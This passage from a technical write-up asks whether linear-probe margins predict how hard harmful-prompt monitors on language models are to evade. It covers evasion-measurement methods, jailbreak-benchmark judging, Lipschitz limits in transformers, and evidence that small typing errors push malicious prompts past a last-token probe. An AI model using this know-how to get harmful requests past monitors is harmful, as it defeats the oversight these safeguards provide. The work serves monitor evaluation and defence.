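An adversary might also be able to choose any change within only some of the dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a random subspace of *k* out of *d* dimensions. They found that the shortest change within it that alters a linear classifier's decision is, with high probability, about √(*d*/*k*) times the margin, an estimate that is accurate once *k* reaches a few hundred. An adversary with access to a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs a change about twice as long as the margin, and one with access to 1% needs a change only about 10 times as long. These figures assume that the subspace is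 random. If it contains *w*, the restriction gives the monitor no extra protection, and if every direction in it is perpendicular to *w*, no available change can lower the score.

### How far apart the classes are

The data also limit how large margins can be on average, however the developer trains the probe. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) proved that when the two classes are equally common and *b* = 0, every linear classifier satisfies

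average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ + 2*MR*

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, *R* is the error rate and *M* is a length that no activation exceeds.

The first term is the largest possible average margin, which the difference-of-means probe attains. The second term is needed because the theorem uses absolute distances, whereas the margin is negative for examples on the wrong side. Switching the sign of a misclassified example adds at most 2*M*, and a share *R* of the examples is misclassified. Even a few errors loosen the bound considerably. For example, with activations up to 100 units long and an error rate of 5%, the second term is 10. A nonzero offset doubles that term, and unequal classes loosen the bound further.

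A developer can compute the distance between the means before training any probe. If that distance is small, an accurate linear probe will have a small average margin. This limit applies to the average over both classes, so lowering the threshold can still give harmful prompts larger margins.

Fawzi and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a classifier can be perfectly accurate but have almost no robustness. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels' brightness gets every image right, but the images' distance to its boundary shrinks to zero as the brightness difference does. No error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance. For four-pixel images, a quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction instead, and the distance to its boundary doesn't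 depend on the brightness difference.

They found a similar weakness in real data. A linear support vector machine distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s fairly well, but its average breaking distance was about a tenth of the average distance from an image to the nearest example of the other digit.

### Regularisation as protection against disturbances

Within these limits, the training method sets the balance between the probe's accuracy on the training examples and their distance from the boundary. Adding a penalty on ‖*w*‖ is a common way to prevent overfitting. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved that it is also equivalent to training against a specific adversary.

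Xu and colleagues show that two ways of training a probe with the hinge loss have the same solutions. The hinge loss is zero for an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise equals the shortfall. The first method minimises the total hinge loss plus *c*‖*w*‖. The second drops the penalty and minimises the largest total loss that an adversary could cause by moving the training activations, where the lengths of all the moves add up to at most *c*. The usual support vector machine penalises ‖*w*‖² instead, which amounts to a different choice of *c*.

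Moving one example by *δ* raises its loss by at most ‖*w*‖‖*δ*‖, so the adversary can add at most *c*‖*w*‖ in total. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one example that is already on the wrong side, where the loss rises in proportion to the distance moved. The theorem assumes that no hyperplane separates the training classes, which guarantees that such an example exists. If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget to move an example through the region where its loss is zero, so the penalty can be larger than the loss the adversary can add.

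*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that, for separable classes, the maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier that withstands the largest disturbance to every training example. This follows from the breaking distance, since the smallest margin in the training set is the largest disturbance that every example can withstand.

The adversary in the theorem of Xu and colleagues is fairly weak, because all the examples share one budget. With 70,000 examples and *c* = 70, it could move one activation by 70 units or all of them by 0.001. An adversary that can move every activation by up to ε is much stronger, but a linear probe is still easy to train against it. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) shows that the worst-case logistic loss is exactly the ordinary loss computed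 after subtracting ε times the dual norm of *w* from each example's score for the correct label. Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training has to search for damaging inputs and may miss the worst ones.

Logistic regression also has a counterpart to the shared budget. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that, for both the logistic and the hinge loss, a norm penalty is equivalent to training against the worst shift in the data when the average distance moved is limited. Most probes use logistic regression, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fits its probes with the hinge loss.

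These equivalences describe the loss on the training set, so they give no radius for a new prompt, whose margin has to be computed separately. Xu and colleagues also note that the standard penalty treats disturbances as equally likely to be large in every direction, and they recommend studying how the data vary before choosing a penalty.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

Every result in this section concerns a vector added to the activation. A person typing a prompt can change only the text, from which the language model computes a new activation. Certificates for text classifiers therefore tend to count changed words, as *CluCERT* (2025) does, instead of measuring distance in activation space. A margin of 6 proves that the monitor will still flag the prompt if the new activation is less than six units from the old one. We can't determine from the probe's weights whether changing one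 word moves the activation by one unit or by twenty, because that depends on the language model.

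## What "hard to evade" means and how a prediction is tested

To find out whether margins predict how hard a monitor is to evade, we have to measure that difficulty separately. We can do this by having people or programs reword prompts to evade the monitor, and recording how often they succeed and how much effort it takes.

### What counts as an evasion

A low score alone doesn't make a rewrite an evasion, because anyone can lower a prompt's score by removing whatever makes it harmful. If a request for help building a weapon becomes a question about the history of arms treaties, a low score is correct.

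The score shows whether a rewrite got past the monitor, but a separate judge has to decide whether the harmful purpose survived. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of getting language models to answer requests they would normally refuse. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant only that the response contained no stock phrase of refusal. When a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing, the same method succeeded in 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. No judge was always stricter than the others. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes for a different method, while the language model gave that method a success rate of 37.3%.

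These experiments tested refusals, not monitors, but a search for evasions has the same problem. It produces many rewrites and needs only one to pass, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can produce a false result. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless rewrites as still harmful. If 100 harmless rewrites score below the monitor's threshold, the chance of recording at least one false evasion is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

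*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the success criterion researchers care about from the judge used as a proxy for it. The paper adds that a criterion can be perfectly precise and still worthless, such as one that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Counting every low-scoring rewrite as an evasion would also be precise, but it would count against the monitor even when the low score was correct.

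### Three measures of difficulty

One way to measure difficulty is the success rate at a fixed budget, meaning the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, even though each attempt still has only a 1% chance. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

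The number of attempts an attacker gets can change which monitor looks stronger. Suppose each attempt to evade monitor X has a 50% chance of success on half the prompts and no chance on the rest, while each attempt against monitor Y has a 1% chance on every prompt. After one attempt per prompt, the success rate is 25% against X and 1% against Y. After 100 attempts per prompt, it is 50% against X and 63% against Y. Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind between two attack methods. One led the other by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of attempts and how the search was organised.

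A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same words the same score every time, so resending them doesn't count as a new attempt. A language model's replies vary, so a monitor that also reads the reply can give the same prompt different scores. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, the language model judge found at least one successful answer for half of them, compared with none when they sent each request once.

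Another measure is the budget to first success, meaning the number of attempts made until one succeeds. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a language model generates until the first unsafe one. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average count is 1/*p*, so it carries the same information as *p*. But the count still makes sense when the chance of success changes between attempts, as it can when an adversary learns from each failure.

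The success rate and the budget can both be read from one curve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the probability of success as a function of the time a person has spent, with separate curves for the same system with and without safeguards. The success rate is the probability at a given time, and the budget is the time needed to reach a given probability.

Research on image classifiers more often measures the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. This suits images because the adversary usually wants a change that nobody will notice. An evasive prompt doesn't have to resemble the original, so rewriting all of it may take no more effort than replacing a word. Measuring the change in activation space would also make the test circular, because a linear probe's margin is the smallest change in the activation that reaches its boundary. For monitors,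 the number of attempts or hours an attacker needs is usually more informative.

### When no attempt succeeds

Some searches run out of budget before they find an evasion. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because it shows only that evasion takes more effort than the budget allowed. Censoring is common when success is rare. Davidov and colleagues give the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million, which 10 attempts will almost certainly not produce.

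Suppose researchers allow 100 attempts to evade a monitor on each of five prompts. They succeed after 10, 20 and 40 attempts on three prompts and never succeed on the other two. Averaging only the successes gives about 23 attempts, but this leaves out the prompts on which the monitor did best. Counting each failure as 100 attempts gives an average of 54, which is only a lower bound. The median is 40 however many attempts the two failures would have needed, because both would have needed more than 100.

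Unequal budgets call for survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026), which applies these methods to alarms for sudden changes in data, explains that a subject counts as a survivor until observation stops. If the search on one of the two resistant prompts had stopped after 15 attempts, that prompt would be included in the share calculated at the first evasion, at 10 attempts, but not in later ones. Four of the five prompts withstand 10 attempts, two of the three still under observation withstand 20, and one of the remaining two withstands 40. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate that 27% of prompts withstand 40 attempts.

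This calculation assumes that the decision to stop has nothing to do with how hard the prompt is. Red-teamers violate this assumption when they abandon prompts that look hopeless. The prompts they continue to work on are easier than average, so the monitor looks weaker than it is. Davidov and colleagues avoid the problem by setting each prompt's limit on attempts before they generate any responses. They train a model to predict the number of attempts from the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to correct its predictions. This gives a number of attempts that a new prompt will withstand with roughly a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the original predictions were poor. The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution and that the process generating the attempts stays the same, so it does not cover a more skilful adversary.

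### Failed attacks, certificates and the CLEVER score

A successful attack puts an upper limit on evasion difficulty, because an adversary needs no more effort than that attack took. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it proves that no change below a certain size will evade the monitor. A failed attack gives neither, since a different method might succeed with little effort.

For a linear probe and changes to the activation, the upper and lower limits both equal the margin, but for a neural network they usually differ. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact breaking distance on small networks, more than 10,000 times faster than the exact calculation. They also proved that, when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, no efficient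 algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln *n* of the exact distance for a network with *n* neurons, unless P = NP.

A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had proposed a substitute that needs less computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower limit without proving one. It divides the gap between two classes' scores by a Lipschitz constant, here the steepest slope anywhere within a fixed distance of the image. CLEVER can't check every point, so it draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, computes the length of the gradient at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to those 500 values and uses the distribution's upper end as its estimate of the steepest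 slope.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the size of the changes that successful attacks made to images. For the image classifier ResNet-50 and a randomly chosen wrong label, the average score was 0.30, and the average change made by the stronger attack was 0.65. A true lower limit cannot exceed the size of a successful change, but for another classifier, Inception-v3, the score did so on up to 25% of images. The researchers report that the excess was fairly small.

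Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds each pixel to one of many closely spaced levels before the image enters a vulnerable classifier. The classifier remains about as vulnerable, but its output is now flat between levels. Practically every random point therefore has a gradient of zero, and CLEVER gives the classifier an extremely high robustness score. Replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp satisfies the conditions of the theorem behind CLEVER, yet CLEVER overestimates robustness just as badly. Goodfellow was most concerned that someone who obtains a high score can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the estimate has failed.

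CLEVER's developers replied that it is a tool for people who design networks and can see every step in them. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they left the rounding step out when computing gradients. On a large image classifier, coarse rounding then lowered the average score for a random wrong label from 0.36 to 0.26, whereas Goodfellow's argument implied that the score would rise sharply. They concluded that this resolved his concerns. In their code repository, they called his comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper".

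The reply works for the rounding example if the designer knows which step hides the gradient. It doesn't answer the more general objection, because sampling more gradients can improve an estimate but can't prove that no steeper point exists. The developers accept this elsewhere. *Towards Fast Computation* describes CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates", and according to the repository notes, its scores are "(usually)" below the size of the changes that attacks find.

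*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's Lipschitz estimates with guaranteed bounds and found them mostly good but occasionally far off. They were about 1% too low on average, which makes a classifier look slightly too robust. For one network, however, CLEVER gave a constant of about 127 at a single point in training and below 4 at all the others. Only the guaranteed method could show that the outlier was an error and not a real change in the network.

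Unlike CLEVER, a linear probe's margin doesn't have to be estimated, and it is a true lower bound on how far activations must move to cross the probe's decision boundary. It may also help predict how many rewrites a prompt needs to evade the monitor, but as with CLEVER, that has to be tested against outcomes.

### Three different predictions

The claim that margins predict evasion difficulty can mean any of the following:

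- **Ranking prompts:** under one probe, prompts with larger margins are harder to turn into evasions.
- **Ranking probes:** among several probes on the same activations, the one with larger margins is harder to evade.
- **Ranking layers or models:** a monitor at one layer, or on one model, is harder to evade than a monitor elsewhere if its margins are larger.

To decide which prompts red-teamers should try first, a developer needs only a ranking of prompts. Choosing between candidate probes requires a ranking of probes. Rechecking a monitor after a model update means comparing activations from two models. Those activations may differ in scale, so the developer must also decide how to normalise the margins.

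Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. Suppose researchers measure the attempts needed for a first evasion on three prompts under each of two probes:

| | Margins | Attempts needed | Average margin | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Probe B | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 10 |

Under either probe, prompts with larger margins always take more attempts to evade detection, so the margin ranks prompts perfectly. But all of probe B's margins are larger than all of probe A's, even though probe B takes half as many attempts to evade on average, so a developer who chose the probe with the larger margins would choose the weaker monitor. This could happen if rewording a prompt tends to move its activation much further towards probe B's boundary than towards probe A's.

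### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of prompts, we check whether the one with the larger margin was also harder to turn into an evasion. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

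Take four prompts with margins of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and costs of 10, 30, 20 and 40 attempts. They form six pairs. The only disagreement is between the prompts with margins of 4 and 6, whose costs are 30 and 20, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Tau uses only the order of the values, so the effort needed to evade the monitor doesn't have to rise in proportion to the margin. Tau can also handle some censored values. A prompt still detected after 100 attempts ranks above one that evaded the monitor after 40, but the order of two prompts both still detected after 100 is unknown.

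A tau of 0.67 from four prompts is weak evidence. Of the 24 ways to order four prompts by difficulty of evasion, four disagree with the margin order on at most one pair, so a meaningless predictor would do at least this well one time in six. Small samples are a particular problem when ranking probes, because each probe contributes only one average margin and one average difficulty. Testing three probes on 100 prompts each still gives only three pairs of probes to compare.

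Pooling prompts from different probes doesn't solve this. Together, the six prompts in the table form 15 pairs, of which seven agree, seven disagree and one is tied, so tau is 0 even though it is 1 for each probe separately. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* when they used tau to test margins and other predictors on 1,344 image classifiers. The training setup affected robustness so strongly that they also calculated tau with one training choice held fixed at a time.

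Averaging tau over many settings can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 candidate predictors of a network's accuracy on new data. None worked across the whole range of settings, and average-based statistics had hidden some of the failures. A test of margins should therefore report results for the worst settings alongside the average.

### Controls for a fair test

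Two monitors are comparable only if researchers test both with the same harmful prompts, the same definition of success and the same kind of adversary. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless tests of AI systems to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a comparison that no amount of data would make meaningful.

They also need the same false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything is impossible to evade, and lowering the threshold increases every harmful prompt's margin without making the probe better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Researchers should therefore set each threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless prompts before computing the margins.

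Equal effort is harder to arrange. Nguyen and colleagues note that two methods may produce the same number of responses while one uses far more computation, for example by calling other models. The adversary must also know as much about one probe as about the other. If researchers develop rewrites against probe A and then reuse them on probe B, probe B may look robust only because nobody has attacked it directly.

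Most searches for evasions involve chance, so researchers should repeat each one from different random starting points. If two runs differ on which prompts are hard, no predictor can closely match both. Researchers should also retrain the probe with a different random seed. This applies a recommendation from *Position* (2025), a critique of measures that are supposed to predict how well neural networks generalise, to check whether a measure is stable under small changes in training that hardly affect the network's performance. If the probe's margins double after retraining but it is just as hard to evade as before, the margin reflects something other than evasion difficulty.

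The margin also has to do better than simpler predictors. A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts well may have large margins, high recall and a high AUROC, and be hard to evade. A developer would then learn nothing from a correlation between margin and difficulty beyond what the ordinary test results had already shown. A more informative test is to compare probes with nearly the same AUROC and recall and check whether those with larger margins are still harder to evade.

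Finally, the test should leave out harmful prompts that the monitor misses before anyone rewords them. Their margins are negative and their evasion difficulty is zero by definition, so including them makes the margin look like a better predictor than it is. Suppose the margins of four flagged prompts are unrelated to their difficulty, giving a tau of 0. Adding four missed prompts produces 28 pairs. In all 16 pairs of a flagged and a missed prompt, the flagged one has both the larger margin and the greater difficulty, and the six pairs of missed prompts are tied on difficulty. Tau rises to 16/28 ≈ 0.57, although the margin still doesn't predict which flagged prompts are harder to turn into evasions.

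## Why a guarantee on activations does not carry over to prompts

An adversary can change only the text, so a developer needs to know how much rewording it takes to move an activation by its margin. According to premise 2, moving an activation far requires a large or unusual change to the prompt.

### The Lipschitz-margin rule

Premise 2 would give a guarantee if there were a known limit on how far the activation moves per unit of change in the input. We can measure changes in the input using embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. Write *x* for the embeddings of a whole prompt and *h*(*x*) for the activation that the probe reads. If this map has Lipschitz constant *L*, then for any two inputs

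‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

An input change smaller than margin/*L* therefore moves the activation by less than the margin, so the monitor's decision stays the same. If the margin is 6 and *L* is 2, this guarantee covers every input change smaller than 3, but if *L* is 1,000, it covers only changes smaller than 0.006.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) builds this rule into the training of image classifiers. The method adds to each wrong class's score an amount proportional to *L* and to the radius to be guaranteed. Training can then reduce the loss only by scoring the right class far above the others or by lowering *L*. One version of the rule treats the last layer separately and needs a Lipschitz constant only for the layers below it. This version also applies to a probe, with the probe as the last layer and the language model in place of the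 lower layers.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a recent systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives much the same rule. Brau and colleagues stress how much depends on *L*. An ordinary image classifier can have a much larger margin than one trained to keep *L* small, yet lose all of it after a far smaller change to the image. They conclude that a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless *L* is known and small.

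### Why the constant is unknown for transformers

The simplest way to bound *L* for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. The product is a valid upper bound, but *L* is that large only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. For an image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a constant about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find.

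The product grows quickly with depth. Each transformer layer adds an update to its input, so if the update has a constant of 1, the general bound for the layer is 1 + 1 = 2. Thirty of these layers give 2³⁰, or about a billion, so a margin of 6 certifies input changes only up to about 0.000000006.

Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, doesn't even have a constant that holds for all inputs. At each position it outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the weights depend on products of pairs of tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that changing the input therefore changes both the weights and the vectors.

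A toy version of attention shows why there is no limit on how much it can amplify a small change in its input. Let each token be a single number, and let the weight that one token gives another be proportional to *e* raised to the product of the two. The output for a token is the weighted average of all the tokens. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. Raising that token to 0.01 shifts weight towards the 10, and the output rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, a small enough change to the first token changes its output by about 6,700 times as much, and larger tokens raise the ratio further.

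Luo and colleagues list several bounds that hold when the inputs can't exceed a given size, all of which grow with the length of the prompt and the size of the inputs. In one of the tighter ones, doubling the size of large inputs roughly quadruples the bound, and so does making the prompt 16 times as long. Transformers normalise their activations before attention, which limits their size. But layer normalisation, a common way of doing this, can greatly amplify small changes when the entries of a token's vector are nearly equal.

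A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so people can type only finitely many prompts, and some pair of them has the largest ratio of activation change to embedding change. That ratio is the constant for typed prompts, but there are too many pairs to search for it.

Researchers have also redesigned attention so that it has a Lipschitz constant, for example by replacing dot products with squared distances. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. A developer who adds a probe to an existing model can't redesign its attention anyway.

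Certification becomes easier if the classifier bypasses the transformer. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that reads embeddings one at a time and keeps a running state. At each token, it multiplies the old state by a matrix *A* and adds a contribution from the new embedding. A disturbance fades if the absolute values in every row of *A* add up to less than 1. If the largest row sum is 0.9, the total disturbance never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times what a single token can add, however long the text is.

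For each comment in a toxicity dataset, Thapliyal calculated the range of scores that small shifts of the embeddings could produce, and certified the comment only if the whole range lay on the correct side of the threshold. A training penalty that pushed the largest row sum below 1 raised the certified share from 41% to 59%. The certificates don't cover edits to text, since changing a token replaces its embedding with another that may be far away. The proof also covers only the linear classifier. In tests of a more elaborate version, logistic regression on the average embedding detected harmful prompts at least as well as that version did, but it provided no certificate.

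### The reachable shift

A Lipschitz constant has to cover every possible input, but a monitor only has to withstand rewordings that keep a prompt's harmful purpose. We can define the relevant quantity for those rewordings directly.

Let *D*(*x*) be the signed distance from a prompt's activation to the boundary, so that *D*(*x*) is positive when the monitor flags the prompt. The reachable shift *S*(*x*) is the largest fall in this distance that an allowed change of prompt can cause:

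*S*(*x*) = maximum of *D*(*x*) − *D*(*x*′) over all allowed rewordings *x*′

For a flagged prompt, *D*(*x*) is the margin *m*. A rewording *x*′ evades the monitor exactly when *D*(*x*′) is zero or negative, which means that the distance has fallen by at least *m*. An evasion therefore exists if and only if

*S*(*x*) ≥ *m*

The Lipschitz-margin rule follows as a special case. If no allowed change is larger than *r*, the reachable shift is at most *Lr*, so a margin above *Lr* rules out evasion.

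Suppose a harmful prompt has a margin of 6 under one probe and 3 under another, but rewording can lower the signed distance by 8 under the first and only 2 under the second. Rewording can then evade the first probe but not the second, even though the first has twice the margin. Margins reliably rank probes or prompts only when the shifts that rewording can achieve are similar. They may not be similar, because they depend on the direction of *w* as well as on the language model.

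Dividing the margin by the reachable shift removes the effect of scale when comparing layers, because both quantities grow in proportion to the activations.

Unlike the margin, the reachable shift can't be computed from just the probe's weights and one activation. The largest fall found by searching over rewordings gives a lower bound, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Even an exact value would show only whether an evasion exists. The number of attempts needed to find one also depends on how many rewordings move the activation far enough.

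### How far typing errors move an activation

Typing errors are a good test of premise 2 because they change very little text and usually leave the meaning intact. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured their effect on the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activations before and after at four layers of each model. They used only errors that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so that they could compare each token with its counterpart.

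At the altered token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed. About ten tokens later, the rotation had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. When a prompt contained two errors, the rotation after the second was up to twice as large as with one error.

An angle has to be converted into a distance before we can compare it with a margin. Two activations of length *R* form two equal sides of a triangle, and if the angle between them is θ, the third side has length

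2*R* sin(θ/2)

A rotation of 43 to 56 degrees therefore moves the activation by 0.73*R* to 0.94*R*. But many probes read only the last token of the user's message, and how far that token's activation moves depends on how close the error is to the end. The next table gives David and colleagues' measurements at that token in Llama's final layer, with distances calculated from the angles.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the readout | Rotation | Distance moved |
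|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06*R* |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08*R* |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14*R* |
| Final question mark becomes an unusual mark | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46*R* |
| Different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59*R* |

Changing one punctuation mark moved the activation about three-quarters as far as switching to an unrelated prompt. (The paper's discussion section gives 43 to 56 degrees as the last token's rotation, but those figures are for the altered token.) In a short question with several errors, the last token's activation rotated by 44.2 degrees, more than the average angle between unrelated prompts. Premise 2 is therefore not true in general, because a small, ordinary edit can move an activation a long way.

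These distances are the most that each move could reduce the margin, and a move reduces it that much only if it points directly against *w*. In a random direction among Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a move of 0.46*R* would typically change the signed distance by only about 0.007*R*. So if a prompt's margin is below 0.46*R*, the angle alone can't show whether the monitor still flags it.

Recall gives more direct evidence, because it falls only when activations cross the boundary. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's last-token activations, using about 168,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 29 public datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 97.4% of the malicious test prompts. They then added common spelling, capitalisation and punctuation errors, which changed 3.3 characters on average, mostly near the end of each prompt. Recall fell by 12 points to 85.4%.

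AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993, and recall at a 5% false positive rate fell by only 2.8 points. A new threshold could not restore the original performance, because malicious prompts fell below the threshold more often than harmless ones rose above it. In a separate check, another language model judged that the three models had understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of 594 cases.

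A few typing errors erased the whole margin for roughly one in eight of the malicious prompts that the probe had flagged, even though nobody had chosen those errors to fool it. An adversary who can choose any rewording must be able to shift the activations at least as far, since typing errors are among the changes allowed. But we can't tell from the recall figures whether the prompts that slipped through had the smallest margins.

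The loss in recall depended heavily on which tokens the probe read. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help, and recall fell by 12.5 points. With a linear probe on the average of the last 16 activations, it fell by only 0.9 points. If one activation moves by 0.94*R* and the other 15 stay still, the average moves by only about 0.06*R*.

Averaging didn't help against every pattern of errors. When David and colleagues put errors in about half the words, a probe that applied a small neural network to every token and averaged the results lost 16.8 points, while the probe that read only the last token lost 6.9. The reachable shift depends on which changes we allow, and a probe that resists one kind well may be badly exposed to another.

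A more effective remedy relied on how quickly the effect faded. The researchers appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and trained the probe on the activation at the end of this text, which the model discarded before replying. With this method, the errors reduced recall by 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for a probe trained on prompts with similar errors.

The rotations were similar in all three models, but the researchers tested recall only on Llama. The probes were also much less accurate on kinds of data they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the type of probe, even without typing errors.

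### Most activations belong to no prompt

The margin can also understate how hard a monitor is to evade. The shortest path to the boundary ends at a point in activation space, and there may be no prompt that produces an activation there. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, but their activations are isolated points, which leave gaps in a continuous space.

In activation steering, a researcher with access to a model's internals adds a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activations. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point of its target space.

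The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights fall in such a set with probability zero. So the proof only needs one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero. Since there are countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

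The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions, such as the widely used GELU, and weights initialized at random from a suitable distribution. Training may then take any finite number of steps. The first version covers random steering vectors. A second covers steering vectors constructed in the usual way, as the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts. A third covers vectors chosen to force a match at one token, and shows that the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

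Moving an activation against *w* until it reaches the boundary is much like steering, and for a difference-of-means probe the direction is the same as in the second version. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because it assumes that the same vector is added at every token. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that any prompt produces an activation exactly at the nearest boundary point.

The lack of an exact match doesn't make evasion any harder, because a prompt can come very close to a point without matching it. Suppose the scores that prompts could produce were exactly the multiples of 0.001. A score drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely not equal any prompt's score, but some prompt would score within 0.0005 of it.

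A harmful prompt can evade the monitor by producing any activation on the unflagged side of the boundary, so it doesn't need a match. Ordinary harmless prompts produce such activations all the time. The theorem doesn't establish whether a rewording that keeps the harmful purpose can do so too, because it would hold whether anyone could evade the monitor or nobody could. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work.

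In experiments on three models with at most about a billion parameters, they tried every vocabulary token at each position and kept the one whose activation came closest to a target. For natural activations, this recovered the original prompt exactly. For steered activations, no token matched even at the first position, and the closest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt. This suggests that no other prompt of the same length produces activations near the steered ones, although the search fixed one token at a time and could have missed better combinations.

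In another test, some longer prompts changed the models' behaviour in the same way as steering, while their activations moved further from the steered ones. A prompt can therefore have the same effect as steering without moving the activations in the same way, and a prompt that evades the monitor need not cross the boundary near its closest point.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so two prompts could in principle produce the same stored activation. The researchers repeated their tests on a model with weights rounded to four bits and again found no matches.

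### Certificates that count changed tokens

A certificate can avoid the map from text to activations by counting edits to the text itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors of harmful prompts against token substitutions. A certified radius of 2 means the detector will still flag the prompt after someone replaces any two tokens with any others. For a prompt of 15 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that covers about 260 billion different prompts, too many to test one by one.

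The method is a form of randomised smoothing that masks tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. It makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token with probability β, runs the detector on every copy and averages the outputs. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the average is at least τ.

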